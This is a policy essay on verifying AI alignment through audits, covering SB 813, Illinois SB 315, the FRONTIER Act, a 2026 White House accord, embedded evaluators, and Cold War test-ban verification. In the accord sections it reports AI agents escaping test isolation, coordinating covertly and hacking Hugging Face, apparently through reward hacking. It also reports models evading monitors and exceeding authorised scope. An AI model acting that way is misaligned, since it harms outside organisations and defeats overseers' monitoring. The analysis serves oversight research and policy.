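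Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, took a similar idea to state legislatures. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), it promoted voluntary panels that would test models and applications, and companies that met the panels' standards would get some legal immunity. In comments reprinted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), Fathom argued that independent verification organizations (IVOs) could adapt to new technology faster than fixed rules. It compared them to the body that sets American accounting standards, federal cybersecurity frameworks, and LEED, which certifies green buildings. These are weak precedents for verifying alignment because the first two mainly set standards for companies to follow, and LEED awards points for features that an assessor can observe.

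### How California's SB 813 lost its legal shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, with Fathom as its sponsor. The bill originally called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations".

| Version of SB 813 | What the private body would do | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certify that developers took heightened care and followed best practice | Certification defeats claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
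| May 2025 | Certify particular models and applications | Courts presume that a certified model's developer took due care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | Certify models and applications that meet its requirements | No presumption among the listed provisions |
| September 2026, as signed | Assess AI risks for companies that choose to hire it | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |

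The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) sharply criticised the March version of the bill. It gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. In that example, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier. Fathom hoped to become one and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

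The shield would have been especially unfair if a model had a hidden objective. A certifier could have honestly approved the model after the best available tests, and the people it later harmed would have received nothing. McNerney agreed to weaken the shield in April 2025. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the May version as creating a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The signed law is closer to what the Consumer Attorneys of California had wanted. They opposed the bill, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good private standards.

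Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California designates an IVO for its "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". The state therefore vouches for the auditor's competence, but it must publish a statement that it isn't endorsing any model. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, and must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

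The rules for removing an IVO changed in the same direction. In the March 2025 version, the attorney general could revoke an IVO's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Under the signed law, the agency is to consider misconduct such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor record-keeping. An IVO that competently uses the best available methods but misses a model's hidden objective would probably keep its designation.

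A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer "covered" audits. SB 813 defines these as audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not seek a job with a client during an audit, or take on work if a financial or business interest would likely impair their independence. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have banned auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. None of AB 1405, SB 813 and SB 53 requires frontier developers to undergo an audit.

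### Illinois requires audits of promises

Illinois requires audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The audit duties begin in 2028. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditor verifies that a developer has complied with its own published safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to evaluate the model or decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* therefore makes the audits sound more ambitious than they are when it calls them "safety audits of frontier AI models".

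Suppose a company promises to run a sabotage test before every release and to delay the release if the model fails more than 2% of the time. An auditor can check that the company ran the test, calculated the failure rate correctly and obeyed its own limit. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the company still passes the audit. A company that promised a 0.1% limit and released a model with a 0.2% failure rate would fail the audit, even if that model was much safer.

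Another problem is that some promises are too vague for an auditor to find that a company has broken them. NYU Stern gives the example of a framework in which a company writes that it "may also solicit external expert input". Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That is three times the maximum under SB 53, so companies have even more reason to promise little in Illinois than in California.

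Technology trade groups opposed the audits as premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. This is a strong objection to audits that judge whether a model is safe. It applies less to checking whether a company keeps its promises, since auditors in other fields have long checked whether companies follow their own procedures. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill after amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit.

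### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. It would require an audit much like Illinois's and add a far more demanding assessment for the largest companies.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
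| Main question | Has the developer substantially followed its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who checks | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Start | One year after enactment | One year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence |

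Roughly five companies would need an IVO, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Companies would find it harder to pass the compliance audit with vague promises than they would in Illinois, because a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill supplies the text for one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that the two representatives released in June. The draft had two categories of developer, while the new bill has three and reserves the IVO assessment for the top one. The new bill also includes an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft for a federal bill would also let the federal government block some models, but a power to block models doesn't by itself provide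 a way to decide which ones are dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act would largely displace state audit rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets of the bill's clause on state laws. SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duties on developers. Trahan was reworking the bill in November, so any of this may change.

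### What an IVO applicant would have to know

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan covering its benchmarks, methods, staff qualifications and procedure for correcting faults. The under secretary would have to find every element of the plan "adequate to ensure that frontier models assessed by the IVO achieve acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

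This test differs from negligence law's Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and its catastrophic risk amounts to an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If a $100 million safeguard would halve that risk, a developer that left it out would be negligent under the Hand formula, but the model would meet the bill's definition even without the safeguard. The definition allows more danger from more useful models, and it doesn't distinguish between those who benefit and those who bear the risk.

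An applicant would therefore need to estimate the benefits of models that don't exist yet, the ways each could cause a catastrophe, and how much each safeguard would help. The probability that a model has a hidden objective is one of the hardest to estimate. If an IVO puts it at 10%, and thinks such a model would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the overall chance of a catastrophe from a hidden objective is 1% a year. If the model then passes a test that catches 58% of hidden objectives, as AuditBench's best tool did with planted ones, and never flags a clean model, that chance falls to about 0.45%.

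For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion before the test and $4.5 billion after it. Both are below the $50 billion of benefits, so the model is acceptable either way. For a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the expected loss is $1 trillion before the test and about $450 billion after it, so the model is unacceptable either way. The test changes the verdict only if the catastrophe would cost between $5 trillion and about $11 trillion. To make the model acceptable in the $100 trillion case, the test would have to catch about 96% of hidden objectives. Until tests are that good, an IVO's verdict will often depend more on the size of the catastrophe it assumes than on its test results.

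An IVO could avoid this problem if the company restricted the model's access to the internet, had people approve its most dangerous actions, or kept it away from sensitive systems. If these measures cut the chance that a model with a hidden objective causes a catastrophe from 10% to 0.01%, the expected loss in the $100 trillion case falls to $1 billion without any test of the model's goals. But the IVO would then have to show that the restrictions hold, and heavy restrictions would also reduce the model's benefits by making it less useful to customers.

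The word "ensure" makes the licensing test look nearly impossible to meet, and the bill doesn't settle how strictly officials should read the word. A strict official could reject every applicant because nobody has a method that ensures the required result for models whose safety depends on their alignment. A more lenient official could reason that the definition already allows some risk, and license an IVO with a sensible plan.

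A very large developer's duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with room for clients. If no applicant qualifies under the strict reading, the duty never begins, and the developer can go on releasing models with only the compliance audit. A lack of adequate tests would then prevent the assessment but not the release, which is the opposite of the Kalkar rule for German reactors.

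### How an IVO could lose its licence

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models it had verified fail, or had failed, to reach the acceptable level. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make them. This exception would not protect an IVO that missed a hidden objective because no test could find it.

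It would be hard to establish that a verified model had fallen short. A model with a correctly estimated 1% annual risk of disaster will still cause one in about one year out of 100, and a model that had fallen short could go a decade without causing one. The March 2025 version of SB 813 used significant harm as its trigger, which officials could observe, but an IVO could have lost its designation through bad luck alone. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is fairer but requires officials to redo the assessment that the IVO got wrong.

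An IVO must also lose its licence if "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete" for verifying acceptable mitigation. That could happen quickly. An IVO whose plan depended mainly on reading models' chains of thought would have had serious trouble when GPT-6 Astra arrived. Applicants must explain how their methods will keep pace, but they can hardly describe a replacement that hasn't been invented yet. If several IVOs used the same method, they could all lose their licences at once, leaving developers with nobody to hire.

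The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so losing its licence is the main penalty for poor work. The exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, few insurers would cover an IVO against a billion-dollar disaster. But people injured because an IVO was merely careless could not recover damages from it, so officials would have to do nearly all the policing of IVOs.

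### What follows a bad assessment

An IVO's unfavourable report wouldn't stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to judge whether those steps were adequate. The developer would also publish a redacted report. It could face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or misrepresenting its response. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the corrections, although the Commerce Department's regulations could.

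An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its internal use. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. This settles a question the Senate negotiators had left open, in the developer's favour. If an IVO reported that it couldn't tell whether a model was aligned, the secretary would have little basis for an order.

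### Where each law falls on a scale of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and look at risks across the whole company. At levels 3 and 4, auditors make progressively fewer assumptions, until they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider both levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

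The levels are older than the final texts of these laws, so any match is approximate.

| Law or bill | What an auditor must determine | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing, unless a company commissions an audit or another law requires one | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the company followed its own framework | 1, or 2 with broad access to records |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The same, with access to records, staff and systems | 2 |
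| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Whether safeguards keep catastrophic risk below a model's benefits, including in internal use | Access typical of 2, for a conclusion that may need more than 4 |

Even a level 4 audit might not support the IVO's conclusion, because it rules out deception only by the company. A developer could hand over every record, answer every question honestly and still not know that its model had a hidden objective. Better access would help an auditor catch a company that hid bad test results, but it wouldn't provide a test for hidden objectives if the company doesn't have one.

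Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if an IVO decides that an earlier finding no longer holds. The paper's contributors include staff of Fathom, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. Their admission that the higher levels aren't feasible is more credible because some of their employers might gain work from mandatory audits.

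### Evidence from hiring tools and polluting factories

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no pass mark. The auditor mainly compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Making this calculation is far easier than auditing a frontier model for catastrophic risk.

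In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. Employers that published nothing hadn't necessarily broken the law, since it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. In another 2024 study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They found that the law's vague definitions had left companies and auditors to decide what it meant, and that auditors struggled to get the data they needed.

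Enforcement was weak as well. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem. A company can't easily dispute that it spent $10 billion on AI, and officials can watch five companies much more closely than thousands of employers. The bill also gives IVOs a right to unredacted records and requires them to report any limits on their access. But vague standards are still hard to interpret, and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" is much vaguer than a ratio of selection rates.

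Most of these laws also let companies choose and pay their auditors. The best evidence of how this affects audits comes from Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported a two-year experiment there. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

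Neither California nor the FRONTIER Act goes that far. California bars IVOs from accepting fees that depend on their findings, and the federal bill does the same for compliance auditors. But a developer can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. An IVO has only about five potential clients, so losing one could mean losing a fifth of its market. The federal bill also requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual government report on whether IVOs are independent. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other payment models and into standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

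Rechecking also improved the Gujarat audits, and the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. That would work well for a claim that a model resisted certain attacks, because another team can repeat the attacks. If the claim is that a model has no hidden objective, it would work poorly, because a second team using the same tests would probably reach the same conclusion even if it was wrong.

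### Will a market develop the missing methods?

Supporters of mandatory audits reply that the methods will develop once companies have to pay for audits. NYU Stern argues that Illinois's law will be a "much-needed catalyst" for auditing expertise and standards, and that the delay until 2028 gives everyone time to prepare. The academics who supported SB 813 similarly argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a traditional agency. This reasoning has some merit, because auditors with guaranteed clients can hire researchers, and a legal right of access would let them study models that companies might otherwise keep from them.

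But demand produces better methods only if buyers or regulators can recognise them. A rival can expose a poor jailbreak test by breaking a model that an IVO certified as resistant. But if two IVOs certify that a model has no hidden objective, one after a month of careful work and the other after a day, nobody may ever learn which audit was more reliable. The company then has a strong reason to hire the cheaper IVO.

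The under secretary could give applicants models with planted objectives, as AuditBench did, and compare how many each applicant finds and how often it reports one in a model that has none. An IVO that did well would offer a service of real value, even if planted objectives are easier to find than natural ones. The FRONTIER Act would allow such an exam but doesn't require it, since it leaves the licensing procedures to regulation. Brundage and colleagues also propose that governments, philanthropists and AI companies fund research and pilot audits aimed at levels 3 and 4, which suggests that they don't expect the market to reach those levels on its own.

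## The 2026 White House accord and companies' checks on their own models

Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. In the meantime, six technology companies have promised to let outsiders audit them. On 29 September 2026, their executives joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. "Super intelligence" here is the administration's new name for AI, which Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day, and does not refer to the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

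### Monitoring alignment and auditing the monitors

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the wording of the accord's four "layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | What each company promises |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models", for example on hacking and on biological and chemical threats, and to "ensure" that the models don't break into computer systems or use them in ways nobody intended |
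| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | To obtain "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems |

Alignment appears only in the accord's first layer, where companies promise just to monitor it. A company keeps this promise if it looks for misalignment and fixes what it finds, even if its model has a hidden objective that the monitoring missed. The promise about hacking is much stricter because "ensure", read literally, requires companies to guarantee how a model will behave in every situation, which no developer can do.

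The external auditor assesses the controls, not the model's alignment, and the company decides what it intends those controls to do. Suppose a company has software that reads 1% of its agents' transcripts and alerts staff to anything suspicious. An auditor could satisfy the accord by confirming that the software reads 1% of transcripts and that the alerts reach somebody, then reporting that the control works as intended. A more demanding audit, which would also satisfy the accord, could plant 200 simulated break-ins among the transcripts the software reads. If the software flagged 190 of them, it would probably catch between 91% and 98% of similar break-ins, but only in the 1% of transcripts it read. That result wouldn't cover a model that had learned to evade monitors, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's tests.

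The signatories nevertheless say the four layers will give the public confidence that the technology itself works as intended. An auditor who has examined only the controls can't support that conclusion.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, supervising agency, government certification or detailed standards for what auditors must test. The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them.

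### Agents that reached outside their tests

Mascellino links the promise about hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. One of OpenAI's involved an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

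The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that it believed were isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

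Three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's August report on the incident concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This looks more like reward hacking than a plan to escape from OpenAI, but the investigators had little time to establish a motive. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days on site. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, while reading 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take about 1,170.

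The researchers therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said he lacked good ways to understand the aims of many AI agents working together. If investigators struggle to explain misbehaviour afterwards, an auditor has even less chance of establishing the aims of a model that hasn't misbehaved yet.

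An auditor who checked the company's controls could still have been useful before the attack. A working monitor should detect hundreds of supposedly isolated agents communicating with each other, whatever their motives. An auditor can test this by having a few agents send harmless messages and timing how long the company takes to react. The accord is better suited to catching this kind of failure than to finding hidden objectives.

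### What companies' own tests have caught and missed

OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. Delaying a flagship model is expensive, so this is good evidence that OpenAI acts on at least some bad results. But finding one fault doesn't show how many others the same tests miss.

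The accord might not have required this decision. OpenAI would have had to fix the problem, but none of the four layers expressly forbids releasing a model in the meantime.

Outside evaluators have often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the version saved shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do serious harm inside the company, for example by corrupting its successor. And many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether monitors cover every internal use, as well as on the model. Apollo stood to gain from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a company for an extended period. But a test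 of the finished model does come too late to prevent a break-in during development.

Earlier testing helps only if managers act on the results. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's board committee could help, since independent directors would receive reports from the safety teams and auditors.

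### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei had proposed a more ambitious form of outside checking on 12 September, when he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators and giving them access like that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and other practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make these evaluations credible. Its conditions are much more specific than the accord's word "independent". The letter says evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose how much access they had, have no other significant business with the company, and not accept payment that depends on what they find.

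Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information agreed in advance, and that METR can publicly object if it thinks the redactions go too far.

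The evaluators can't see customer data, protected conversations with lawyers, or certain details of how the models are built. Anthropic worries that the design details could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Withholding them could become important if developers adopt designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read, as some experts fear they will after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic intends to share the details when there is a strong enough reason, but it makes that decision itself.

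Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's aim as closing the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Even if the arrangement worked perfectly, evaluators would know only as much as Anthropic, which can't rule out a hidden objective either.

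OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. ITPro describes their tasks, and Mother Jones describes most of the limits on them.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to |
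| Goodfire | Models during training, using interpretability | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The work is narrower than METR's own proposal for assessing alignment |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers it can consult |

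Apollo's assignment comes closest to an attempt to verify alignment. Apollo will have four months inside OpenAI, compared with three days for its tests of GPT-6 Astra, and will see training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged. It has a good chance of learning whether the safeguards notice misbehaviour that testers stage, but even if it finds no covert misbehaviour, there could still be some that it missed.

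NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, is harsher and argues that the assessments aren't truly independent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI's claim that it meets the White House accord is plausible. If so, OpenAI can keep its promise to the president while giving evaluators less access than Altman promised them.

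### Deadlines without a standard for auditors

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have already admitted may count towards the 31 December deadline.

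Companies will therefore have to hire auditors at least a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the importance of developing auditing standards, but it gives no date for those standards. The White House said the external auditor would "monitor model safety", but the accord gives the auditor the narrower job of assessing the company's controls.

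The government has separately assigned two tasks on AI, neither of which requires anyone to check whether the companies have kept their promises. Trump's order on terminology gave officials until 28 November to prepare legislative language defining "super intelligence", which Congress would then have to pass. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new interagency Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes its report due at the start of February 2027.

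### Whether to start with a voluntary promise

Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories left open turning the four layers into law "over time", but committed to them regardless. The better argument for a flexible approach, made in National Law Review, is that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete. A voluntary scheme can also start sooner. METR was working inside Anthropic about two weeks after the signing, though the accord had little to do with this because Amodei had made his pledge earlier.

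Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she describes a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. Another auditor might agree to leave the most serious risks out of its assessment, and customers could still mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. The gaps she describes are real, though Schellman sells AI audits and would benefit from formal qualifications for auditors.

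The companies could fill those gaps themselves, since they promised to meet regularly and set standards. But Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Unlike a voluntary accord, an act of Congress authorising the meetings could remove that risk.

Nobody can enforce the accord directly, as critics say, but companies that sign it are still subject to other laws. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised an independent audit it never had would be taking a serious legal risk. The risk would be much lower for a company that hired a lenient auditor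 for a narrow audit and described the audit accurately.

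## Arms-control treaties and what inspectors could count

Unlike the companies that signed the White House accord, which answer to courts and regulators, the United States and the Soviet Union had no authority above them, and each expected the other to cheat if it could. When they agreed to limit their weapons, they mostly chose limits that each could check for itself by counting large objects or detecting explosions. Negotiators use the term "national technical means" for methods that don't require entering the other country, such as satellites, radar and distant seismometers.

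| Agreement | What it limited | How the other side could check | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | National technical means | Underground tests |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Warheads per missile |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No agreed system | Secret programmes |
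| SALT II, 1979 (never in force) | Launchers and bombers, with lower limits for multiple warheads | Satellites and observation of flight tests | Warheads in storage |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | Inspections and satellites | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
| START, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Long-range launchers and their warheads | Inspections, exchanges of data and satellites | Short-range weapons |

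### Why the 1963 test ban left out underground tests

In July 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Press, in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test*, calls the negotiations unusual because scientists began them, hoping to lay a foundation for the diplomats. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the experts agreed that tests in the air and the oceans were easy to detect. Deep underground tests were much harder to detect, because the only signal that escaped was a seismic wave, and earthquakes produce those too.

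The experts relied on one clue, the direction of the first ground movement, to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upward. In an earthquake, at least some stations should first record a downward movement. Western scientists pointed out that somebody could reverse a station's reading by switching a few wires, so they wouldn't rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

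In August the experts recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. They expected it to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. The experts based all this on a single contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957.

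In January 1959 the United States told the Soviet Union that, based on a new series of tests called Hardtack II, the same network would identify 90% of events only above about 20 kilotons, which was worse than previously estimated. James Fisk, who had led the American experts, considered the new data much more reliable than Rainier's, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. But only two of the eight new underground explosions had produced enough seismic data to evaluate the network. On this basis the seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists had lowered that estimate to about zero.

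The physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could weaken the seismic signal from a bomb by a factor of as much as 300 by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. An American panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. Soviet delegates accepted the theory but doubted that it would work in practice, and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break it. The Americans had a good reason to study evasion, because a detection method needs testing against somebody who is trying to defeat it. AI researchers build models that sandbag for the same reason.

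The negotiators never agreed on the number of inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered three. By early 1963 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and Khrushchev would accept two or three.

The gap between a quota of three inspections a year and a quota of eight mattered less than it seemed to. In 1962 American officials estimated that 10 to 15 unidentified events above the proposed threshold would occur in the Soviet Union each year. If one of 12 such events were a secret test, three random inspections would have a 25% chance of reaching it, and eight would have a 67% chance. But if four of the 12 were tests, even three inspections would have a 75% chance of reaching at least one. A country that needed several tests to develop a weapon would have taken a large risk under either quota.

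Richards and Zavales point out that scientists can estimate how well a network works, but that whether it works well enough is a political question. Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban. The treaty that he and Khrushchev settled for in 1963 does not mention verification, because both governments assumed that national technical means would be enough to detect tests in the air, in space and under water.

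Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor such tests to the standard the United States had demanded in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. The dispute helped by leading the American government to increase its funding for seismology from about $0.7 million a year to many times that amount. Negotiators who wait for better methods can get them, but in this case the weapons programmes advanced faster than the negotiations.

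The two sides also nearly adopted a misleading unit. In 1960 both were willing to ban underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. Later measurements equated that magnitude with about 10 kilotons at the American test site in Nevada but 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock was different, so the same limit would have been four times as strict at the Soviet site.

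### Launchers that satellites could count

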